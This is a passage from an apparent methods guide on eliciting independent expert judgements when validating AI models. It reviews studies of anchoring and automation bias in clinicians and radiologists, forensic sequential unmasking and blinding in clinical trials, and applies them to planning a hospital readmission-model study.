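In this experiment, radiologists gave a provisional answer for each image before seeing the model's output for it, but they had already seen its output for earlier images. By the twentieth X-ray, a radiologist had seen nineteen outputs and could have learned what the model tended to flag. Clinicians who are meant to give independent expectations should therefore do so for every case before seeing any output.

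A larger trial with doctors found less difference between the two orders. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when the model gave its analysis first, 82% when they wrote their own first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's analysis first did 8.9 points better. The model alone scored about as well as any of the groups, so physicians could do well by following it closely, but they would not be forming an independent opinion.

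Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers influenced the model. Physicians who worked first pasted their answers into the conversation with the model, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the model had. Developers who generate explanations with a language model therefore need to keep the experts' expectations out of its input, or the comparison will show agreement that came from the experts' own input.

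Order can matter even more outside medicine. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 American adults read an AI summary of an Amazon product's customer reviews and four actual reviews, in one order or the other, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each. The researchers had edited the summaries to be plainly positive or negative. A summary moved people's attitude by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews but by only 0.4 when it came after, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Anchoring would explain this, but so would the fact that a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews.

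Participants judged poorly how much the summaries influenced them, as did the lawyers who called the dice irrelevant. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it had influenced them more than the reviews in about 28%. These were lay people buying dog leashes and bin bags for a hypothetical friend, so the effect may not be the same size in specialists.

### Doctors with faulty advice

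The experiments above used errors that a model happened to make. Researchers can learn more about how experts treat errors by planting them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

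Physicians offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger still.

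The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much harm the AI's errors did. Suppose physicians would have scored 70% on the three altered cases without AI, 90% with sound advice and 62% with flawed advice. Then 20 points of the 28-point gap would come from the benefit of sound advice and 8 from the harm of flawed advice. If physicians without AI would have scored close to 90%, nearly all of the gap would be harm.

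Other experiments do include such a baseline, and they found that wrong AI advice made people less accurate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to wrong AI advice answered correctly about 18 percentage points less often than people without it. They were also more confident and less willing to suspend judgement, and paying them for accuracy did not noticeably reduce the loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct recommendations greatly improved accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it well below the level without AI.

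Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by a wrong prediction. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggested the right category and 46% when it suggested a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

After their Pakistani trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable three other language models had rated the recommendation. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without.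 They may have checked doubtful recommendations more carefully, as intended, or they may have followed the traffic light as readily as the others followed ChatGPT and scored higher because its advice was better. The trial can't separate these explanations.

### Separating anchoring, deference and good sense

A radiologist who accepts a model's red triangle might do so for different reasons. The triangle may bring signs of the disease to mind, which is anchoring and would happen even if the radiologist knew that the triangles were random. The radiologist may assume that a computer is right and look less carefully, which is deference to automation, or automation bias. Or the radiologist may know that the model is usually right and give its prediction appropriate weight. All three raise agreement with the model, so we can't distinguish them by the agreement rate or the weight of advice.

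Researchers can isolate deference by keeping the advice the same and changing its source. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* asked clinicians to estimate the probability that patients with advanced cancer would soon die, then showed them advice attributed to either an algorithm or another clinician. The weight of advice was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the clinician. This difference doesn't prove bias, because clinicians might have good grounds for believing that algorithms predict death more accurately than colleagues do. To rule out that explanation, the researchers would need to give both sources the same record of accuracy.

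To isolate anchoring, experimenters need a number that participants know to be uninformative, like the dice in the sentencing experiments. None of the experiments with models described here included one. To detect reasonable use of a model, experimenters need to vary the quality of its advice and tell the experts how good it is. People who treat a model as evidence should adjust their judgements less when they learn that it is often wrong. They should also rely on it less if they know the subject well. This fits *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, which found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

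The developers of the readmission model could combine these designs. In the invented results below, four groups of clinicians estimate a patient's risk, and every group's average is 40%. The groups then see different things before they estimate again.

| What clinicians see between the two estimates | Average second estimate | What the additional movement represents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | Second thoughts (1 point) |
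| A figure of 60%, which they know belongs to another patient | 44% | Anchoring (3 points) |
| An estimate of 60% from a colleague with a stated record of accuracy | 48% | Use of the advice as evidence (4 points) |
| The same estimate from the model, with the same stated record | 52% | Deference to automation (4 points) |

Clinicians who saw the model's estimate moved 12 points toward it, a weight of advice of 0.6, but only 4 of those points came from treating the estimate as evidence. Whether 4 points is the right amount depends on how accurate the colleague and the clinicians are. The breakdown also assumes that the effects are additive, but deference could strengthen anchoring if clinicians who trust the model search harder for facts that support its figure.

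The larger obstacle is recruiting enough experts. In the trial on dying patients, individual first estimates had a standard deviation of about 19 points. If each clinician judged one patient and the developers compared only the second estimates, they would need roughly 350 clinicians per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. Subtracting each clinician's first estimate from the second and having each clinician judge many patients would reduce that number a good deal, but probably not to the 8 and 11 radiologists in the two groups that Fogliato and colleagues compared.

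## What seeing an explanation adds

A clinician who sees only a predicted readmission risk of 60% has to work out why this patient might return to hospital. If the screen also shows that the estimate rests mainly on a Friday discharge, three earlier admissions and poor kidney function, the clinician can skip that work. Their final estimate may move by the same amount in both cases. But the developers of the readmission model want to know whether clinicians' reasons match the factors behind the model's estimate, and a clinician who has already read those factors can no longer give an independent answer.

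### How the model's reasons become the expert's

An explanation draws attention to the features it lists and away from everything else. Eye tracking shows that this effect can be strong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with prompts from an AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists examined the images less closely, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. Some of this fall was probably deference to the AI, because a missing prompt also amounts to a prediction that nothing is wrong. Still, a feature ranking could narrow a clinician's attention in a similar way. A clinician who would otherwise have asked whether the patient lives alone may not think to ask after reading a list of eight features that leaves it out.

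People also tend to read explanations as causal. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, point out that people easily mistake a feature's contribution to a prediction, which is a fact about the algorithm, for a fact about the world. For example, if a ranking shows that being over 56 raised the predicted risk of long unemployment, a reader may conclude that being over 56 keeps people out of work. A written rationale makes this mistake even easier because it joins the features into an argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent text from language models conveys more confidence than the output deserves, though it found no direct tests of this. If anchoring works through selective recall, as Strack and Mussweiler proposed, an explanation supplies supporting facts that people would otherwise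 have to recall themselves.

In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), misleading explanations lowered people's performance even though the AI's suggestions were correct.

Once experts have read an explanation, it is very hard to tell which of their reasons are their own. Suppose a clinician says, after seeing the ranking, that patients who go home on a Friday wait longer for a community nurse. The clinician may have known this for years or may have just thought of it to make sense of the ranking. Asking won't show which, given how badly estate agents and lawyers judged what had influenced them. With a prediction, the developers can compare the clinician's first and final estimates. To make the same comparison with an explanation, they need a list of reasons that the clinician wrote before seeing it.

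### Knowing which defect to look for

Developers sometimes show experts an explanation, hoping they will spot a flaw in the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can do this. They studied spurious signals, which accompany the right answer in the training data but have no meaningful connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. To create these signals, they added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

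Two hundred people then judged dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants worked either from the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations:

- SmoothGrad, a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the prediction
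- TCAV, a score for how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes
- a ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction

| Median recommendation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
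| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants who used TCAV rejected the spurious models. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests doubt but not rejection. The warning alone didn't help either, as people who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a higher median rating than the sound one. TCAV's success makes sense, because it scores only the concepts that somebody thinks to test, and the warning told people what to suspect. Heatmaps can also mislead by highlighting a tag the model ignores. A drawback of the warning was that the TCAV users who received it also rated the sound model lower. About half of the participants had never trained a machine-learning model, and the researchers did not recruit them as experts on dogs, so specialists might do better.

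Adebayo and colleagues hid the possible defect from the group they call "blinded", but every participant saw the model's output. In the readmission example, the developers could hide the change in how the hospital records discharge dates without hiding the model's ranking, or the reverse. The experiment concerns only the first kind of hiding. It does suggest that people get more from an explanation if they already suspect a specific problem, and clinicians who have written down their expectations are more likely to suspect one.

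### Explanations that match what people already believe

Wan and colleagues studied how explanations interact with people's existing beliefs. Their experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres of a European public employment agency. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor saw an algorithm's assessment of that person's risk of being out of work for a year or more, given as low, medium or high. The counsellor kept or overrode the assessment, then rated their confidence in the final version from 1 to 5. In three randomly chosen centres, the screen also listed the six features that SHAP ranked as most influential.

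The researchers expected counsellors to feel more confident when these features matched their own beliefs about unemployment. They inferred those beliefs by using a regression to find the seven characteristics that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments. The seven included age, receipt of a social integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. The researchers then counted how many of the seven were among SHAP's six features. The averages below come from their regression results.

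| Average confidence in the final assessment | No features match | Four or more match |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP features not shown | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| SHAP features shown | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Showing the features raised confidence by only 0.03 points when four or more matched, but lowered it by 0.25 points when none did. Wan and colleagues describe the 0.28-point difference as confirmation bias, in which an explanation that fits people's beliefs makes them more confident, but most of the difference is a loss of confidence when the explanation did not fit. Cases with no match also seem to have been uncommon, and the difference shrank to 0.03 points when the researchers included cases with up to two matches in the comparison group.

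The reported significance levels make the result look more certain than it is. Wan and colleagues randomised job centres but ran their significance tests as if they had randomised individual assessments. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test based on the actual assignment could not give a p-value below 0.05.

A bigger problem is that counsellors made every assessment after seeing the algorithm's. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the regression strictly describes the combined judgement of the algorithm and the counsellor, but they assume that it comes close to the counsellor's own. Yet a counsellor who usually kept the algorithm's assessment would appear to agree with it about which characteristics matter, whether or not they did. The features on the screen could also have changed what counsellors believed, which may explain some of the matches. In a second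 analysis, the researchers inferred beliefs from the cases in which counsellors overrode the algorithm. This is better, because an override at least shows that the counsellor disagreed. The difference was 0.27 points when counsellors raised the risk and 0.10 when they lowered it. But even an override is a response to the algorithm's output. The researchers could have measured the match directly by asking counsellors beforehand which characteristics matter.

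If a similar effect holds for clinicians, their confidence in a model's prediction will depend partly on whether the explanation lists the features they expect. This is sensible if those features are the right ones. But clinicians could also lose trust in an accurate prediction because its explanation is unfamiliar, or keep trusting a poor one because its explanation is familiar. Wan and colleagues measured confidence, from which we can't tell how often either happened.

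### Three experts and 16,384 features

In the *DECODE* case study, three researchers with experience in interpretability checked explanations of 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into units that ideally each stand for one concept. Three language models had each written a short explanation of every feature from example texts that activate it. The experts saw these texts with clusters of similar phrases from the three explanations underneath. Each expert gave only 85 to 106 features a final category by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest.

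The designers wanted experts to look for a pattern in the texts before reading the clusters, but the system did not enforce this order, and one expert read the clusters first. For a feature whose cluster was labelled "missing", this expert looked for that idea in the texts, found few matches and marked the explanation as needing revision. At a later stage the expert noticed that the texts expressed the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the judgement to "well-explained". The same expert reversed two more judgements in this way, and the researchers attribute all three cases to anchoring. The other two experts, who read the texts first, did not show this effect.

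In these cases the explanation made the expert too strict. Reading "missing" seems to have led the expert to look only for the word's literal meaning, and so to reject an explanation they later accepted. Contamination can therefore lower agreement as well as raise it, so frequent disagreement doesn't prove that a developer's experts judged independently.

A sample of three experts provides very little evidence about how common this is. If one of them would have made such mistakes in any reading order, there was a one-in-three chance that this was the expert who read the clusters first. Late changes of category were also fairly common. The published counts imply that the three experts marked 13, 23 and 30 features as well explained at the final stage, although every feature at that stage had earlier been labelled as needing a revised explanation. Many of those labels probably came from the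 classifier or an automatic threshold, but some of the changes may have been experts correcting themselves without any anchoring.

The manual labels of the expert who read the clusters first also matched the researchers' later reference labels slightly better, with a macro-F1 of 0.65 against 0.60 and 0.63 for the others. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. The reference labels are not independent ground truth, because one of the researchers settled them after consulting a language model's written reasons. Still, there is no sign in the scores that reading the clusters first made the final labels worse. The case study is useful mainly as a detailed example of how an explanation can misdirect an expert's search.

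### Heatmaps that made wrong advice less persuasive

The best evidence in favour of showing explanations comes from breast radiology. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. Two of the radiologists had little experience, two had a moderate amount and two had a lot. They read the mammograms first alone, then with an AI's recommended category, and finally with the category and a heatmap of the areas the AI relied on. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the researchers secretly made 30% of the recommendations wrong but plausible by moving them one category on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks.

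In the altered cases, heatmaps cut the rate at which radiologists switched to or followed the AI's wrong advice by about half, whether they saw the advice before or after making their own decision. For half of these cases, they saw the AI's recommendation first, and they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. For the other half, they read the mammogram first and could then revise their answer. They changed a correct reading to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%) without heatmaps and in 31 of 180 (17.2%) with them.

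When radiologists saw the AI's output first, heatmaps helped the least experienced most, cutting the rate at which they followed wrong advice from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced followed wrong advice 30.0% of the time without heatmaps and still did so about one time in six with them. These comparisons are rough because there were only two radiologists at each level. The heatmaps didn't seem to reduce accuracy when the advice was sound. On the unaltered cases, accuracy was 86.2% when the radiologists worked alone and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps.

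Answering first did little to protect the radiologists' final judgement, whereas the veterinary radiologists in the other experiment rarely revised theirs. The 36.1% may include cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category without any advice, so the benefit of answering first could be even smaller than the difference between the two rates. Answering first still gives the researchers a record of the unaided reading.

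The heatmaps may have cut the rates by less than half. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between readings, gives odds ratios of 0.56 and 0.61, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 from the raw counts. Applying the adjusted ratios to the rates without heatmaps gives rates of about 24% with them. AuntMinnieEurope does not explain why the adjusted and raw ratios differ.

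Every radiologist also saw the heatmaps in the last phase, after reading the same mammograms twice and working with the AI for a full phase, so some may have learned to distrust it. A second phase with the AI but no heatmaps would have shown how much the rates fall through practice alone. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* describes a related precaution, in which four radiologists classified 200 images alone twice, six weeks apart, to measure each one's consistency.

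Pesapane and colleagues ran their experiment at a single centre. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a deployed system would be. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the results are best read as evidence that heatmaps can reduce the effect of wrong advice, not as an estimate of how often radiologists follow such advice in practice. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that explanations don't always make wrong advice more persuasive.

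### Why an explanation might protect or mislead

Heatmaps did not prevent the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues from giving sharply worse ratings when the supposed AI suggested a wrong category. The interface also displayed a heatmap, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). As in Pesapane's experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong (12 of 40). However, the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions, which, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, served to establish the system's credibility. The experiment had no comparison group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether they helped a little, did nothing or made the ratings worse.

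One likely reason for the different results is how the errors arose. Pesapane and colleagues altered the recommended category. If they left the AI's heatmaps unchanged, a radiologist could have seen a worrying category next to a heatmap that fitted the original, milder one. An actual error may not provide that clue, because the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation. The heatmap can still expose the mistake if the model relied on the wrong place, such as a tag in the corner of the film. But if the model relied on the right lump and misclassified it, the heatmap will highlight the lump and look reassuring. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study trusted a model much more when its heatmap covered the correct part of the lung, even if its faithfulness score was close to zero.

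Explanations also help more when experts can check them against the case in front of them, as when a heatmap points to tissue that a radiologist can examine. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which annotated advice on chest X-rays clearly improved the accuracy of physicians who were not radiologists, but improved radiologists' accuracy only slightly. Perhaps the annotations mainly helped people who might otherwise have missed the finding. Clinicians cannot check a ranking of readmission features in this way, because one patient's record does not show whether day of discharge deserves second place. They can only compare the ranking with what they already believe, much as the job counsellors did.

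People also check less when checking takes more effort. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 crowdworkers to review suggested figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions, which the workers could compare with tables from the companies' reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct every error they flagged. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Specialists have more reason to be careful than crowdworkers, but a busy clinician has a similar incentive to accept a feature's rank if disputing it requires writing a paragraph and accepting it requires no writing.

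An explanation can improve an expert's decision and also influence the reasons the expert gives for it. Suppose a heatmap highlights a small mass that a radiologist would have missed, and the radiologist looks again and correctly reports a suspicious lesion. The patient benefits, but the radiologist's view of which area mattered most is no longer independent evidence that the heatmap highlighted the right area.

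## Deciding what to hide, from whom and until when

Once a radiologist has seen the heatmap, nobody can recover the opinion they would have formed without it. Developers therefore have to decide what to hide before they approach the first expert. They list every piece of information in the study, mark whether an expert needs it to form an expectation, and write down who may see it and when. The list should include things that don't look like information, such as the order of the questions and whatever the elicitor knows. (The elicitor is the person or system that puts the questions to the experts.)

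Forensic laboratories and clinical trials have long dealt with the same problem. Forensic scientists have worked out detailed rules for the order in which experts see information, and trial researchers have measured what happens without blinding.

### Fingerprint examiners who knew the story

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested at an unknown time in the following year. A colleague then gave each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in its hunt for the Madrid train bomber. Each pair actually came from the expert's own casework, and the expert had declared it a match in 2000. The instructions were to ignore the background and judge only the prints.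 Three experts now called their pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one still called it a match.

Examiners are sometimes inconsistent even without a misleading story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who received the same prints again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing their mind, the chance that four or more would do so is about one in 2,200, so ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain the result, even with such a small sample.

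A better objection is that the story was extremely persuasive, since an expert who believes that the FBI's match was a proven mistake has good reason to answer "non-match". That answer is a mistake only because the colleague had asked what the prints themselves show. A clinician who follows a respected model's ranking is in much the same position.

Telling these experts to ignore the background did not protect them. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls it a fallacy that people can remove bias by willpower, and warns that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. Developers who show clinicians the ranking and ask them to disregard it rely on the same instruction.

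Computer output can have this effect even when it is worthless. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared a perpetrator's face with possible matches from face-recognition software. They judged a face as more like the perpetrator when its similarity score was higher, even though the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

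### Linear sequential unmasking

A fingerprint examiner can't avoid biasing information altogether, because the job is to compare a print from the crime scene with a suspect's print. The examiner may start to find details in a smudged crime-scene print because the suspect's print has them. In 2008 Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. Examiners could later revise their analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes.

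Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a biased change makes it visible but does not prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, has four steps:

1. The examiner analyses the crime-scene print alone and documents its features.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in that analysis.
3. The laboratory reveals the suspect's print.
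4. The examiner compares the two and may revise the first analysis only within set limits.

The limit on revisions could be a maximum number of changes, or a rule that examiners may add features but not delete them. Dror and colleagues give most attention to a limit that depends on confidence. Examiners could freely revise a detail they had marked as doubtful, but revising one they had marked as certain would trigger a blind review by a colleague, or the laboratory could forbid it. They cite an FBI study in which a wrong identification involved substantial revisions that the examiner made after seeing the suspect's print. If an examiner marks many details as doubtful at the start, several examiners could analyse the print independently and then reach a consensus before any of them sees the suspect's print.

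The expanded version, usually called LSU-E, covers forensic work generally. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), experts should receive only information relevant to their task and should start with the evidence itself. A forensic pathologist, for example, examines the body before anything else. The laboratory then orders the remaining items so that experts first see whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet to help laboratories apply the method.

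The criteria can conflict. A model's accuracy figure is objective, but it is also biasing, because clinicians use it to decide how far to defer to the model. The case for the four steps rests on reasoning about how bias arises. The 2015 proposal includes no experiment comparing examiners who follow the steps with examiners who don't.

In the readmission study, the clinicians' own knowledge corresponds to the crime-scene print and the model's ranking to the suspect's print. The clinicians record an expectation and their confidence in it, and then the developers reveal the ranking. Developers can allow freer revision after this than a laboratory can. A laboratory has to send one conclusion to court, so a biased revision can replace a sound first analysis. The developers keep both the expectation and the informed judgement, so clinicians can revise as much as they like as long as nobody overwrites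 the first record.

### What unblinded assessors do to trial results

In many clinical trials, assessors judge whether a wound has healed or how severe a patient's symptoms are. If they know which patients received the new treatment, their hopes can influence the judgement. Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured this effect in three reviews of trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. The reviews are *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) and *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) sets the three results side by side.

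| Outcome | Unblinded compared with blinded assessors | 95% confidence interval | Exaggeration of the treatment's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as whether a wound healed | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 36% |
| A score, such as the severity of wrinkles | 0.23 standard deviations more favourable | 0.06 to 0.40 | 68% |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 | 27% |

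Suppose 50 of 100 wounds fail to heal without treatment, and blinded assessors count 40 failures among 100 treated wounds. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. Multiplying it by 0.64 gives 0.43, or about 30 failures among the treated wounds. The unblinded assessors would credit the treatment with preventing 20 failures instead of 10.

In the trials with yes-or-no outcomes, blinded and unblinded assessors nevertheless agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of only 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. The disagreements biased the results so much because they tended to go in one direction. Unblinded assessors counted 35% fewer failures than blinded ones in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. Developers who found that exposed and blinded clinicians gave the same rating to nine features in ten could therefore be wrong to conclude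 that exposure hardly mattered, because the remaining ratings might nearly always move towards the model.

Other evidence points to a smaller bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies, covering 83 trials, that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. It found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86, an exaggeration of 14%. Comparisons of blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials have given mixed results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four such analyses and found practically no difference (a ratio of 1.01), but these mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as deaths, which leave little room for judgement. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) covers 858 trials and reports a ratio of 1.00 for side effects overall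 and 1.01 for the subjective ones. The 36% is therefore probably towards the high end for trials generally.

Rating a feature's importance is highly subjective, which is a reason to expect more bias. In the 2012 review, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, though this difference could be due to chance. The trial estimates don't carry over directly to model validation, because an unblinded trial assessor knows only which answer would be welcome, while a clinician who has read the ranking knows the model's answer as well.

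This bias is much easier to prevent than to remove. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021), no analysis can reliably correct it afterwards.

### The plan for the readmission study

Dror and colleagues (2015) sort biasing information by its source, which helps in drawing up the list. The source can be the evidence (in the readmission study, the patient records), the reference material (the model's output), other information about the case (the description of the study), the examiner's past experience (what clinicians know from other models), or the organisation the examiner works for (the hospital, which may have paid for the model). Developers can't hide the last two, but they can ask clinicians about them and record the answers.

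| Item | Does a clinician need it to form an expectation? | When clinicians see it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a readmission, and which patients the study covers | Yes | At the start |
| What each feature means and how the hospital records it | Yes | At the start, for every feature |
| The list of features to rate | Yes | At the start, shuffled, with unused features mixed in |
| Which features the model uses, and their ranking | No | After every clinician has recorded their expectations |
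| The model's predictions for individual patients | No | After every clinician has recorded their expectations |
| The model's accuracy | No | After every clinician has recorded their expectations |
| Earlier papers about the model | No | After every clinician has recorded their expectations |

The developers reveal the model's output only after the last clinician has answered, because clinicians in the same hospital talk to each other. Keeping clinicians from hearing each other's answers requires separate arrangements. Clinicians who judge many patients should likewise judge all of them before seeing any output.

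A clinician who hears that the model is very accurate may start guessing what it found instead of reporting their own view, even though the accuracy figure doesn't mention any feature. The figure also doesn't help them decide how much kidney function matters.

Developers can't hide a paper that clinicians have already read, but they can screen for clinicians who haven't read it, much as Dror, Charlton and Péron used only examiners who did not know the prints in the Madrid case. They could ask which of several readmission tools a clinician has used or read about, putting their own model in the middle of the list so that the question doesn't single it out. If clinicians need part of a paper, such as its description of the patients, the developers can remove the rest. Hróbjartsson and colleagues gave their own reviewers PDFs to rate the quality of trial comparisons, after blanking out every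 result that compared blinded with unblinded assessors. They report no accidental unmasking.

The patient records also need checking. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinded assessors could see from the X-rays that a patient had received the ceramic implant under study. A discharge note can similarly unblind an expert if someone has typed the model's risk score into it.

The elicitor should not know the ranking. Dror describes interviewers in child-abuse cases whose prior beliefs lead them to steer the interview with suggestive questions. An elicitor who knows that day of discharge ranked second might, without meaning to, ask "anything about timing?" when a clinician seems to have finished. Using a fixed online form or an interviewer who has never seen the output avoids this. Some forensic laboratories use a case manager, who knows the whole case and passes on only what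 the examiner needs. In the readmission study, a developer could do that job by holding the ranking, preparing the materials and staying away from the interviews.

Whoever interprets the answers should also be blind to the model's ranking. If a clinician writes "frail, lives alone", somebody has to decide whether this matches the model's feature "number of previous admissions". A person who knows the ranking will find it easier to see a match.

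### How a list of features gives the ranking away

Developers often ask experts to rate the features a model ranked as most important. Leaving the scores out of the questionnaire doesn't blind the experts, because they can still tell that every item is there for a reason. If the items are in the model's order, the first question also reveals which feature the model ranked highest.

A short list also produces some agreement simply because there are few items to choose from. Suppose the readmission model uses eight features selected from forty columns in the hospital's records. The clinicians pick the five features they consider most important, and the developers count how many of these are in the model's top five.

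| List the clinicians see | Average overlap if they pick at random | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The model's top six features | 4.2 | 4 |
| All eight features the model uses | 3.1 | 2 |
| Those eight and eight unused ones | 1.6 | 0 |
| All forty columns | 0.6 | 0 |

Clinicians who chose features at random from the shortest list would agree with the model on four out of five. They would also be unable to name anything the model had missed.

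*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes how forensic scientists address the same problem with evidence line-ups, in which examiners must find the print that matches the crime scene among several that don't. Mixing unused features into the questionnaire serves the same purpose. Dror recommends asking witnesses who may recognise someone in a video whether they can identify anyone, rather than whether they can identify a named suspect. An interviewer can similarly ask clinicians what affects readmission before asking about day of discharge.

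The wording of an item can also leak. "Aged over 56" in place of "age" reveals where the model draws a line.

Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, took more care than most to blind their experts. They trained a model called CLOUT to predict death among 7,537 patients from an intensive-care database. To rank diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, they removed each one from a patient's record and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They asked four internists and a cardiologist to score 30 of these features for clinical relevance, from 1 to 5. The physicians did not know why they were scoring the features or how CLOUT had ranked them.

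Twelve of the features came from one randomly chosen patient, with four drawn at random from CLOUT's top 20, four from ranks 20 to 50 and four from the rest. The researchers drew the other 18 in a similar way from a ranking for the whole patient population and shuffled all 30. A physician therefore could not infer from a feature's presence or position that CLOUT had ranked it highly.

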